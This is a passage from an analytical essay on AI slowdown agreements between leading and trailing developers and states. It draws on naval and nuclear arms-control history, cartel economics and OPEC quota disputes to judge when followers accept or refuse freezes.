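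The few exceptions are more informative. Meta's chief scientist supported pacing while Meta was well behind, but a personal signature does not commit the company, and the petition asked only for the tools needed to slow down. Nvidia is not competing to build the best model, so its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had no rank to defend. According to IT之家, he nevertheless said on 15 September that AI needs no new safety laws and that the conflict between safety and speed is a false one. A slowdown would presumably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, which is a motive unrelated to rank.

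Musk has been on both sides of the gap between leading and trailing labs. He signed the pause letter of March 2023 in the month he founded xAI, when the company had no model and therefore no lead to protect. But the pause it proposed would have capped capabilities, which is what a newcomer would choose if it wanted time to catch up. His record is consistent both with real concern about AI and with wanting whichever slowdown suited him at the time.

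Smaller companies often care more about access to models than about who builds the best one. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies objected after reports that the US might restrict Chinese open models, according to the Global Times. They were defending cheap models they already use, and a freeze that left those models available would hurt them less than it would hurt a lab trying to reach the frontier.

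### How to tell the motives apart

Public statements are poor evidence of motive because everyone involved has a reason to give the argument that sounds best. A government that mainly wants to overtake its rival would do better to talk about development for all humanity. A commentator with no strong feelings about rank may still accuse those in the lead of self-interest, because it is an effective way to discredit them.

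Changing the offer would reveal more. Each of the changes below should win over people with one particular objection.

| Change to the proposed slowdown | Who should become more willing |
|---|---|
| A ceiling that lets followers catch up, in place of a freeze | Those who object to staying behind |
| Looser controls on chip exports | Those who object to containment, such as Xiang |
| Inspectors inside American labs | Those who expect the leaders to cheat, such as Ma |
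| Test results from unreleased American models | Those who have not seen the danger, such as Xu |

None of the four should change the mind of someone who, like Gao, puts development first. The tests are imperfect because looser chip controls would also help Chinese labs catch up, so they would please a government that cared only about rank. Sharing test results is the best place to begin, since it is easy and does little to change who is ahead. If Chinese labs saw convincing evidence of danger and still refused a freeze but accepted a ceiling, concern about rank would be the most likely reason.

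The timing of a country's change in position could also be evidence, since a follower that is losing ground should become keener on a freeze. In November, two Chinese companies reported setbacks: Tencent announced that its next model would be late, and Alibaba forecast slower growth in its cloud business. The analyst Wei Sun blames American chip curbs, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). *Qiushi* published its warning the same month, which fits the prediction. Gao's speech a couple of weeks later does not fit, and two events are far too few to test the prediction properly.

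A similar test applies to leaders. A leader that feared only the technology would accept a slowdown that let its rivals catch up. Amodei would probably refuse, but he says he also fears a Chinese lead, so his refusal would not show that he is protecting Anthropic's profits. A better test for him is whether Anthropic would accept a rule that let OpenAI or Google overtake it. Its voluntary delay carries a little of that risk, and a longer delay would carry more.

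## Arms-control agreements between unequal powers

Governments have proposed limits on one another's weapons for more than a century. Some of those limits would have kept the trailing side in second place, while others gave it something in return. Archives often record what that side's leaders said in private, so these cases can help show a trailing competitor's motives, which nobody has yet tested by changing the terms of an AI slowdown.

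### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships. That November, at the opening of a conference in Washington, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop immediately, scrap the ships they were building and start no new ones for ten years. The United States and Britain would keep about 500,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 300,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

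Japan's navy wanted 70% of the American total, not 60%, and both navies thought the difference could decide a war. Asada writes in *From Washington to London* (1994) that Japanese planners had seen American war plans and concluded that the US Navy needed at least 1.5 ships for each Japanese ship to cross the Pacific and blockade Japan. The Americans would have 1.67 if Japan were held to 60%, but only 1.43 if Japan had 70%.

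The two sides also disagreed about the baseline. Japan's delegates insisted that their country had 70.5% of America's existing strength, according to *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (Nakatani 2021, 1914-1918-online). Hughes's figures included unfinished American ships.

Japan gave up much more relative to its plans. *The Icarus Factor* (Buckley, 1994) cites an estimate that if the United States, Britain and Japan had all completed their programmes, their ratio in 1928 would have been 10:11:9.

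Japan accepted 60% because its chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, did not believe in those plans. He had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not compete with the United States. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* points out that he also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet.

His naval adviser, Kato Kanji (no relation), also reasoned from American wealth but reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that the United States could manage with a small peacetime fleet because its industry could build warships once a war began, while Japan could not manage with a small fleet. This is an argument about overhang, because a freeze on finished weapons favours the side with more factories.

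In 1936 the American diplomat Pell recorded a discussion of the conference's unpublished minutes in *Memorandum of Conversation*. According to these minutes, the elder Kato asked for help justifying the 60% ratio to the Japanese public and suggested that everyone stop fortifying islands in the Pacific. Hughes agreed, as part of a wider settlement. Article XIX of the treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, banned new bases and fortifications in the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong, Formosa and many smaller islands. Kato had also wanted the ban to cover Hawaii, but the treaty exempted it.

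Without large bases nearby, the American fleet would struggle to fight in Japanese waters, so Japan's 60% was worth more. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. Hughes gave up little in the trade, because he expected Congress to refuse to pay for such bases anyway.

France accepted a tonnage limit only a third of the American one, on condition that the number of smaller warships remained unlimited. Japan and Britain began large cruiser programmes straight after the conference.

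The ratio survived for almost 15 years, but Japan's navy never accepted it. On the day Japan agreed to it, Kato Kanji shouted that as far as he was concerned, war with America started now. The elder Kato died in 1923, and *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes how opposition grew among naval officers through the decade. When the powers extended the limits to cruisers in London in 1930, Japan again asked for 70%. It was allowed about 70% of America's overall total in smaller warships but only 60% in heavy cruisers, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*.

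Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. It was now demanding full equality, and its delegates walked out of the next conference on 15 January 1936, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. The treaty expired at the end of that year.

Resentment of the ratio was only one cause. By then Japan had conquered Manchuria and was turning away from cooperation with the West in general. The United States also felt cheated. In the 1936 discussion, the American negotiator Norman Davis complained that his country had given up its superiority in the Pacific for a promise of political stability and had got instability instead.

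### Stopping the production of bomb material

From 1956 the Eisenhower administration worked on a proposal that every country stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. It is the closest thing in nuclear history to a pure freeze, because each side would have kept what it had already made. Declassified documents collected in *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010) show that Eisenhower argued privately that a halt would leave the United States with a "very substantial nuclear capability". He and his secretary of state saw the proposal as a way to preserve the American advantage.

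The Soviet Union saw this too. Its negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, asked why his country should accept when the Americans had been producing the material for five years longer. Moscow refused until it had caught up. It proposed destroying all nuclear weapons instead, which Washington would not consider.

Britain was even further behind. In 1958 it said it could accept a halt if inspection was adequate and the United States supplied the material to complete the British weapons programme. An agreement between the two allies that July led to exchanges of material and weapon designs.

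American support also depended on the balance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought early in the 1960s that a halt was "not disadvantageous", but by the end of the decade they were no longer sure that the United States had enough. The five main nuclear powers stopped production, or began to stop, only around the 1990s. Pakistan has since obstructed talks on a treaty because it fears that its stockpile is smaller than India's. Two countries that were behind, decades apart, gave the same reason for refusing the same freeze, which is the clearest evidence in the nuclear record for the rank-order effect.

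### The test bans of 1963 and 1996

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. By then the United States had exploded more than 300 devices, France fewer than ten, and China none.

France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Britain, which could draw on American designs, signed at once. China called the treaty a fraud that would protect the monopoly of those who already had the bomb. De Gaulle wanted an independent French force and turned down Kennedy's offer to discuss nuclear help if France stopped testing. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

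China's suspicions had some basis. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A third country could likewise see an AI agreement between two leading countries as an attempt to contain it.

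The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 went further and prohibited all nuclear explosions. This time France and China signed, although both had tested far less than the superpowers. France had carried out 210 tests and China 45, compared with more than 1,000 for the United States. Both had the weapons they thought they needed, even though they had not caught up with the superpowers. France also had data for simulating explosions on computers, so it had less to gain from further tests.

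India was the follower with the most to lose from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It had tested one device, in 1974. It refused to sign, objecting that the treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. India tested again in 1998. The treaty has never entered into force.

### SALT I and the demand for equal numbers

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement in May 1972 that froze missile launchers at unequal levels for five years. The National Academies describe it as a partial freeze.

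| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Multiple warheads | Deployed from 1970, no limit | Not yet deployed, no limit |
| Heavy bombers | Far more, no limit | Far fewer, no limit |

The Soviet Union had more launchers, but the United States had more than twice as many warheads and was fitting its missiles with multiple warheads that could hit separate targets. The United States was also falling further behind in launchers, since the Soviet Union was adding them every year and the United States had no plans to add any during those five years. A freeze therefore suited the United States, which gave up nothing it was about to build.

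*Diverting the Arms Race*, a study of Nixon's nuclear policy, argues that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger were gambling on multiple warheads to restore American superiority. This worked only briefly, because the Soviet Union tested its own multiple warheads in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975, on larger missiles that could carry more of them. The agreement protected the Soviet lead in launchers but not the American lead in warheads. When two sides trade leads in this way, the side whose lead is outside the agreement has to keep competing to maintain it.

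Unequal limits were also hard to defend in public, even in the richest country in the world. Much like Japan's admirals, Congress objected to an inferior number. In September 1972, four months after the signing, it approved Senator Henry Jackson's amendment asking that no future treaty give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union.

In November 1974, at Vladivostok, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, including at most 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads. Brezhnev dropped his demand to count American aircraft in Europe and the British and French forces. The overall limit was close to what the Soviet Union already had, so equality meant letting the side with fewer weapons build up, and it did little to reduce the danger. The SALT II treaty of 1979 adopted these limits with small cuts. The Senate never approved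 it, but both governments largely observed it until 1986.

### The nuclear freeze movement

In the early 1980s, millions of Americans supported a complete nuclear freeze. In 1982, California's voters approved a version that asked both superpowers to halt the testing, production and further deployment of all nuclear weapons, in a way each could check (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's critique, *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*).

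President Reagan objected that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would keep it there. His negotiator Paul Nitze agreed. According to the chapter *The Strategic Concept* in a biography of Nitze, he thought moratoria had tended to benefit the Soviets. Another chapter, *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, reports that he rejected the phrase "arms race" because he thought only Moscow was racing.

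The United States probably did not trail the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had more land-based missiles, and heavier ones, but the United States had more warheads on submarines and bombers, so anyone could choose the measure that supported their policy. A government that believes it is behind will refuse a freeze even if it is wrong. Both sides can believe they are behind at the same time if each looks mainly at what the other does better.

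Reagan had a stronger case against freezing intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had already deployed hundreds of SS-20s, mostly aimed at Europe, and the American missiles meant to counter them had not arrived. A freeze in 1982 would have kept the SS-20s in place and blocked the American deployment, which began in late 1983. Four years later, the two countries agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles of this kind. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Refusing the freeze had led to a better agreement, though few people in 1983 could have been confident that it would, and the intervening years were dangerous.

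### China and three-way limits

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that they extended it in 2021 for five years without conditions. Donald Trump had wanted China to join. A senior Chinese official replied in July 2020 that China would be happy to take part as soon as the United States came down to China's level. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, China repeated that its forces were on a different scale and that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage.

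China has roughly 600 warheads and is adding about 100 a year, while the United States and Russia each have around 4,000 in their military stockpiles. A freeze would keep China in third place. But Beijing has also shown no interest in an equal ceiling, even though a ceiling of 1,550 each would let it more than double its arsenal. Rank cannot fully explain that refusal. Inspections would also expose a small nuclear force, which depends on the enemy not knowing exactly where it is.

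### Why arms control is so rare

Inspection is central to the best-known recent explanation of why states so rarely limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) apply Fearon's puzzle about war to arming. Rivals could agree on the balance of power that an arms race would produce and save the cost of the race. Even a government that insists on superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, so on this view the rank-order effect alone should not prevent a deal.

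In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can watch it. The second state can respond to arming with weapons or war, or offer a deal that rewards restraint. Leaving aside the discounting of future benefits, the first state can be trusted to keep the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two sides together, G is what the cheat gains by succeeding, and k is the cost of trying.

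Suppose S is 20, G is 60 and k is 2. If a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success per period, the deal holds as long as the other side would detect at least 11% of unfinished attempts. If the chance of success is 30%, the other side would have to detect at least 71%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

Close monitoring usually means letting inspectors in, and they may also learn how to attack a base or how weak an army is. A deal needs enough openness to expose cheating but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns. For some weapons no level of openness meets both conditions, so no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that if these conditions did not conflict, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

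They check the model against records from three settings: Iraq from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The records fit well in several places:

- Spies could count battleships in the yards, so the Washington powers limited them without inspectors. Armies and aircraft were harder to count. Britain refused inspections that would have revealed how low its stocks were, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed inferior.
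- Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors mainly at his palaces and at the offices of his bodyguards, where they could have learned how to overthrow him. He had no banned weapons left to hide.
- The first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles failed over American demands to inspect anywhere at any time. The second round succeeded after American engineers designed a sensor for the gate of a Soviet missile factory. It could tell whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

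Coe and Vaynman's comparison of 1964 with 1972 is less convincing. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, and the talks failed. SALT I succeeded eight years later, and Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which could by then count launchers. But the Soviet Union had also caught up. It had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in 1964, so a freeze would have left it well behind, but by 1972 it had more than the United States. Either change could explain why the first talks failed and the later ones succeeded.

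The proposed halt to producing bomb material presents the same difficulty. Tsarapkin complained about American stockpiles, but Eisenhower also hoped that inspections would give Washington "broad access all through the Soviet Union", which alone gave Moscow enough reason to refuse. Monitoring seems to explain which weapons states manage to limit, but rank seems to better explain why the trailing state so often refused.

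### Rushing before a cut-off

Announcing a limit in advance gives every party a reason to hurry its work before the limit takes effect. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union offered to stop nuclear tests if the United States and Britain did too. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes the "many hurried tests" of the seven months before the moratorium began. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, up from 32 the year before, and the Soviet Union carried out 34, up from 16. The moratorium lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

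France and China both tested nuclear weapons in the months before the 1996 test ban. France broke its own moratorium to carry out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, despite worldwide protests. China carried out six during the talks, the last less than two months before it signed. In 1970 the US Senate asked for an immediate halt to new strategic weapons by the United States and the Soviet Union, and two months later the first American missiles with multiple warheads entered service.

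Leaders as well as followers rush to test before a ban, and leaders may do so more effectively. In 1958 the United States added more than twice as many nuclear tests as the Soviet Union. But a follower may need only one more step. France and China used their last tests to complete weapon designs, after which a ban restricted them little. Their rush made it easier for them to sign the test-ban treaty, although it also made the treaty harder to defend in public.

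Hughes announced his proposal by surprise, and its ten-year ban on new battleships ran from that day, which left very little time to rush construction. He wanted to scrap Japan's *Mutsu* as unfinished, but Kato told him on 2 December that the navy had commissioned her two days earlier. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and in return the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

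A seven-month wait would matter more in AI. In the earlier example of two labs that each gain 2 points a month, both would advance 14 points between the offer and the freeze, more than the gap between them. If the prospect of a freeze made them work faster, they would advance further, and the lab with more spare chips would probably gain more. A limit based on models that existed before the talks began would remove much of the incentive to rush, if inspectors could establish which models those were.

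### Which followers accepted

The acceptance condition set out earlier predicts that followers who are catching up will refuse a freeze and those who are falling further behind will accept one. The main cases fit this prediction fairly well.

| Proposal | Trailing side | Its prospects without a deal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Japan, in battleships | Could not afford the race | Accepted |
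| Halt to bomb material, 1950s and 1960s | Soviet Union | Gaining | Refused |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | China and France | Gaining | Refused |
| SALT I, 1972 | United States, in launchers | Slipping | Accepted |
| SALT I, 1972 | Soviet Union, in warheads | Gaining, and free to continue | Accepted |
| Nuclear freeze, 1982 | United States, according to Reagan | Gaining, after a large increase in spending | Refused |
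| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | France and China | Little left to gain from tests | Accepted |
| Three-way limits, 2020 to 2026 | China | Gaining | Refused |

These cases fit the pattern a little too well, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a state which refused limits must have been gaining. Japan is the doubtful case, since it accepted limits although on paper it was gaining fast. Kato Kanji would have refused them, so Japan's acceptance depended on which admiral was in charge.

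Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because America's rivals oppose any stability that preserves the status quo. The table suggests this is too strong. Rivals have accepted an inferior position when the alternative looked worse or when they could still advance another way. But he is right that such acceptance is fragile. Japan wanted parity within 13 years, and the US Congress within four months.

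Leads in different areas helped at Washington and in SALT I, but not in 1982, when each superpower also led in something. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), suggests this is because governments pursue arms control for advantage as well as for disarmament and stability, so each prefers to limit what the other does best. When each side leads in something, the two can trade, but each also has a reason to start by demanding one-sided limits.

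Famous treaties are also a biased sample. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that arms control typically ratifies decisions that states have already made. Hughes gave up bases that Congress would not have funded and ships it might not have paid to finish. In 1972 Nixon gave up launchers he had no plans to build. If most signed treaties are like this, they show that states accept unequal limits when they have to give up little, but they are much weaker evidence about a slowdown that would stop two countries from doing what both badly want to do.

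The examples of refusal are biased in another way. China and France are remembered because they went on to build the weapons they wanted. A state that refused a limit and then fell further behind would be less well remembered, so the record probably makes refusal look wiser than it was.

### Where AI differs

Like battleships, large data centres are big and take a long time to build, and satellites can see them. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning therefore suggests that states could limit data centres more easily than anything else in AI. But compute is also where the gap between the United States and China is widest. Japan's navy spent years resenting a limit of 60% of American capital-ship tonnage. If the American advantage in compute is about 9 to 1, a freeze on chips would leave China with about 11% of the American total.

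Activity inside a data centre is much harder to monitor. The same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference might learn the lab's best methods. A tool like the sensor at the missile factory gate, which lets inspectors check one fact without learning anything else, would be very useful. If states limited only chips, competition would move to algorithms, as it moved from battleships to cruisers after 1922.

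AI also changes much faster than naval technology did. A battleship took years to build, and the Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider new technology. An AI lead of a few months could disappear before negotiators agreed on an agenda. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a secret AI project may have a high chance of succeeding before anyone notices, so a deal would need better detection than most arms treaties had.

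Unlike a battleship, an AI model can be copied, so a spy who steals its parameters has the whole model. This weakens any agreement that rests on the leader keeping its lead. Copying also makes destruction hard to verify. The Washington powers sank or broke up their surplus ships, and inspectors watched the superpowers destroy missiles, but a lab that deleted a dangerous model could keep a copy on a few drives.

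Finally, the Washington Naval Treaty limited fleets that governments owned, but most frontier AI belongs to companies, which compete with one another both within each country and across the Pacific. If the United States and China agreed on a ratio for compute, the US government would still have to decide how to divide the American share among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. A trailing American lab could have good reason to lobby against the ratio even if China accepted it.

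## Cartels with unequal members

A cartel is an agreement among competitors to sell less or charge more than they otherwise would. All the members profit while the agreement lasts, but each would profit even more by breaking it while the others kept to it. Most countries ban cartels, so members can't ask a court to enforce the agreement. AI labs would be in much the same position if they agreed to slow down without a government's help, and economists have worked out in some detail when unequal companies can sustain a cartel.

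### Which member is tempted to cheat

In the simplest model, the members have equal costs and sell the same product. Together they can earn a monopoly profit of Π a year, and a member with a quota share s gets sΠ. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is how much a member values next year's profit compared with this year's. A member that stays in the cartel can expect

sΠ + dsΠ + d²sΠ + … = sΠ / (1 − d).

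If it secretly cuts its price a little, it takes every customer and earns Π once. The others then start a price war that leaves nobody any profit. Staying is at least as good as cheating if

s ≥ 1 − d.

When d is 0.8, a member will stay only if it has at least a fifth of the market. A member with 10% can expect half of Π by staying and all of Π by cheating, so it cheats. To keep it in the cartel, the larger members would have to double its quota. At most five members can have a fifth each, so a cartel of six cannot be stable.

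Cartels also need members who expect to compete for a long time. A lab that thinks the AI race will be settled within a few years has a low d, meaning it gives little weight to later profits, because they may never come. When d is 0.5, a cartel can last only if it has two members who split the market equally.

#### Limited capacity

The simple model assumes that a small member could suddenly serve the whole market. *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) drops that assumption. If the firms other than the largest could together serve the whole market, each firm needs a quota of only (1 − d) times its own capacity to stay in the cartel. With d at 0.8, a firm that could serve 10% of the market will stay for a quota of 2%.

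If the smaller firms can't serve everyone, the largest firm becomes the hardest to keep in the cartel. Suppose it could serve the whole market and its rivals together only 40%. In a price war it would still have the other 60% of customers to itself, so the threat of a price war does little to deter it from cheating. The cartel then holds only if d is at least the largest firm's share of total capacity, which is 100/140, or 0.71. If the rivals together could serve the whole market, 0.5 would be enough.

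Compte and colleagues apply their model to Nestlé's takeover of Perrier in 1992. Perrier could supply more than twice the French market for bottled water, while Nestlé and a third company, BSN, could each supply about a third of it. By their formula, the three could collude if d was about 0.6 or more. Fonseca and Normann (2008) point out that a merger involving the largest firm leaves fewer competitors but makes them more unequal. The takeover alone would have raised the threshold to about 0.75. The companies planned to give BSN one of Perrier's springs, which would have made the two remaining firms roughly equal and lowered the threshold to 0.5.

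Inequality can sometimes make a cartel easier to sustain. If three firms could each serve the whole market, they need a d of at least 0.67. If one could serve twice the market and the other two could each serve half, a d of 0.5 is enough, because the small firms gain less by cheating but can still punish the large one.

#### Different costs

Richard Schmalensee's *Competitive Advantage and Collusive Optima* (1987) compares ways for firms with different costs to share the gains from a cartel. In an invented example, the price is 100 minus total sales, and the two firms' costs per unit are 0 and 20. When they compete on quantity, they sell 40 and 20 units respectively. They then agree to cut their outputs by a sixth each.

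| | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm |
|---|---|---|
| Profit when competing | 1,600 | 400 |
| Profit in the cartel | 1,667 | 500 |
| Change | +4% | +25% |

The low-cost firm gains little from a cartel because it was already doing well. The two firms could earn 2,500 together if the low-cost firm made everything and paid the other to close, but both would have to trust that payment. A leader with a large advantage may therefore have little interest in a cartel unless the firms can pay each other.

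In a 2005 model by Helder Vasconcelos, where larger firms have lower costs, the smallest firm is the most tempted to exceed its quota, and the largest is the most tempted to abandon the price war that is supposed to punish cheating. Garrod and Olczak (2014), in *Collusion under Private Monitoring with Asymmetric Capacity Constraints*, find that when firms can see only their own prices and sales, collusion gets harder if the largest firm has more capacity or the smallest has less.

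Models disagree about which member is more likely to cheat, largely because they differ on how fast a small member can grow. A trailing lab that could quickly rent many chips resembles the small member of the simple model, which cheats. A trailing lab that is short of chips resembles the small firms in Compte and colleagues' model, in which case the leader needs more watching. China's shortage of compute puts it closer to the second case. But a cartel can keep up a price war for as long as it takes to punish a cheater, whereas a lab that cheats may win the AI race before anyone can punish it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, where racing can win the whole contest, the follower is harder to keep in the agreement than the leader.

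### Experiments with unequal pairs

In *Duopoly Behavior in Asymmetric Markets* (1992), Mason, Phillips and Nowell paired people and had each choose how much to produce, at least 35 times in a row. In 19 pairs both players had low costs, in 21 both had high costs, and in 25 one had low costs and the other high. The mixed pairs cooperated less and took longer to settle into a pattern. In such experiments, the high-cost player tends to be the one who spoils cooperation, by producing slightly more than they would if both players competed.

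*Information And Cost Asymmetry In Experimental Duopoly Markets* (Mason and Phillips, 1997) compared pairs of players who knew how profitable the other was with pairs who didn't. Equal players cooperated more when they knew, but unequal players produced the same total either way. The low-cost player's share of that total was larger when both knew.

Communication helped more, but it mainly helped the weaker player. Fischer and Normann, in *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly*, found that players with unequal costs hardly cooperated when they couldn't communicate. When they could, high-cost players gained at the expense of low-cost ones. Low-cost players did better if they had won their position in a contest than if it had been assigned by chance. When communication was optional, low-cost players often chose not to talk.

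A leading AI lab could easily behave the same way, since it has little to gain from talks about dividing a market and probably thinks it earned its lead. But nothing in these games could hurt both players at once, so a leader that feared a catastrophe would have a reason to talk that Fischer and Normann's low-cost players lacked.

### How long real cartels last

Real cartels are harder to study because, as *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes, most known cartels are ones the authorities caught, and these may not be typical.

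With that caution, cartels have lasted longer than the theory might suggest. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) found in *What Determines Cartel Success?* that cartels last about five years on average. Many collapse within a year, but many others last five to ten years, and a few last for decades. Cheating ends some of them, but more often they end because new competitors enter the market, or because conditions change and the members can't agree on new terms.

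Levenstein and Suslow's later statistical study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), found that cartels were significantly less likely to break up if they had a compensation scheme, meaning a plan for what to do when demand shifted. About a third of the cartels had a scheme for transfers between members. Cartels that punished suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, but punishment may not have caused the collapse, since a cartel that is working well has nobody to punish. The members' own discount rates also affected how long a cartel lasted, as the condition s ≥ 1 − d predicts, while market interest rates did not.

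#### Buying back the excess

Producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, ran one such scheme in the early 1990s, and producers of citric acid ran another. Each company had a sales quota and reported its sales to the others. A company that had exceeded its quota at the end of the year had to buy an amount equal to the excess from companies that had sold less than their quotas.

Suppose the cartel price is 100 a ton and a ton costs 60 to make. A company that sells one ton too many earns an extra 40. It then loses that 40 because it has to pay 100 for a ton it could have made for 60. The scheme therefore cancels the gain without a price war or proof that the company cheated. It also works when a company exceeds its quota by accident.

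The weak point is that companies report their own sales. Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz showed in 2011 that honest reporting can still be in each member's interest if the cartel becomes more likely to collapse when the reported total looks too low.

Unequal size was a problem even here. The American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) was new to lysine but had built a huge plant, and it threatened to flood the market unless the established producers agreed to divide up sales. ADM was catching up fast, and the others had to give it a large quota.

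*The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* mentions another way to compensate members, used by a cartel of Canadian petrol stations, which let some stations change their prices later than others. In AI, excess compute might be easy enough to hand back, but a lab that has made excess progress can't return what it has learned.

### OPEC and its baselines

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is an agreement among governments, so it can set quotas openly. Since 2016 it has set them with Russia and other producers, as OPEC+. As NBC New York explains, each member has a baseline, the most oil the group recognises it as able to produce, and members cut the same percentage from their baselines. A country with a low baseline therefore gets a low quota, even if it could produce more.

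In July 2021 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) blocked an agreement over its baseline of 3.168 million barrels a day, a figure from October 2018 that its energy ministry called "outdated", according to S&P Global (2021). The UAE had invested heavily since then and wanted a baseline of about 3.8 million. An analyst quoted in World Oil's *OPEC infighting threatens a higher crude output deal* warned that any change would open "Pandora's box", since other members might ask for changes too.

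The UAE settled for a baseline of 3.5 million barrels a day, as Gnana (2021) reported in *Opec+ ends deadlock and will boost supply in August*. Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Russia also got higher baselines in the same deal. The increases totaled about 1.6 million barrels a day, of which the UAE got only 332,000.

#### Angola and the UAE leave

Angola had the opposite problem, as its output had fallen from a peak of 2 million barrels a day in 2008 to about 1.1 million. It had been unable to fill its quota since 2019, according to Oil and Gas Investor, so the quota did not limit its production. In June 2023 OPEC+ raised the UAE's target for the following year and lowered Angola's. Outside consultants then reviewed Angola's capacity, and in November the group cut its quota again, bringing the total reduction to 350,000 barrels a day (Mitchell and Griffin, 2023). In December Angola announced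 that it was leaving OPEC, saying that membership no longer served its interests, according to DW's *Angola to leave OPEC over reduced oil production quotas* (2023).

A follower that is losing ground should welcome a freeze, and Angola had accepted an old baseline that overstated what it could produce. It left once the group updated that baseline. The UAE was growing and wanted its own baseline updated faster. OPEC+ tried to satisfy the UAE partly at Angola's expense, and eventually both countries left.

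The UAE left OPEC on 1 May 2026, after almost 60 years as a member. Its quota was just under 3.5 million barrels a day, but its state oil company said it could produce 4.85 million. Connelly (2026) calculates in *What Does the UAE's Departure Mean for OPEC+?* that the UAE used 66% of its capacity in 2025, compared with 77% for Saudi Arabia and 84% for Kuwait.

How unfair this was depends on whose capacity figures are right. The US Energy Information Administration, in *UAE's exit from OPEC+ reduced the group's share of crude oil production* (2026), puts capacity that year at only 4.2 million barrels a day for the UAE and 11.6 million for Saudi Arabia. On those estimates, the UAE used about 81% of its capacity and Saudi Arabia about 80%, so the UAE had no more reason to complain than Saudi Arabia did.

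Leaving OPEC has probably benefited the UAE so far. OPEC's figures show the UAE producing 470,000 barrels a day above its old quota in September, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026), though the state oil company disputes the data. The war with Iran makes it hard to tell how much leaving contributed. One analyst said that it "clearly helped", while another mainly credited the UAE's willingness to restart exports early despite the risks.

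#### The dispute over 2027

OPEC+ hoped to end these arguments by paying an American consulting firm to measure what every member could produce, which took two years. Iraq rejected its figure of about 5 million barrels a day because it says it can produce 5.2 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*, 2026). Kazakhstan also thought its figure was too low. On 29 November the group put off using the results, and it may not set new targets until June 2027 (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, 2026). Iraq has warned that it may leave the group unless its quota goes up.

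An AI agreement that based limits on each side's existing compute would invite the same disputes, and faster growth would make them worse. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow 16-fold during a two-year review. Such limits would also encourage a rush to buy chips before each count, like the rush to test nuclear weapons before a ban.

### Cartels that slowed technology

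Most cartels restrict sales. At least two groups of carmakers restricted technology, which makes them closer to a coordinated AI slowdown.

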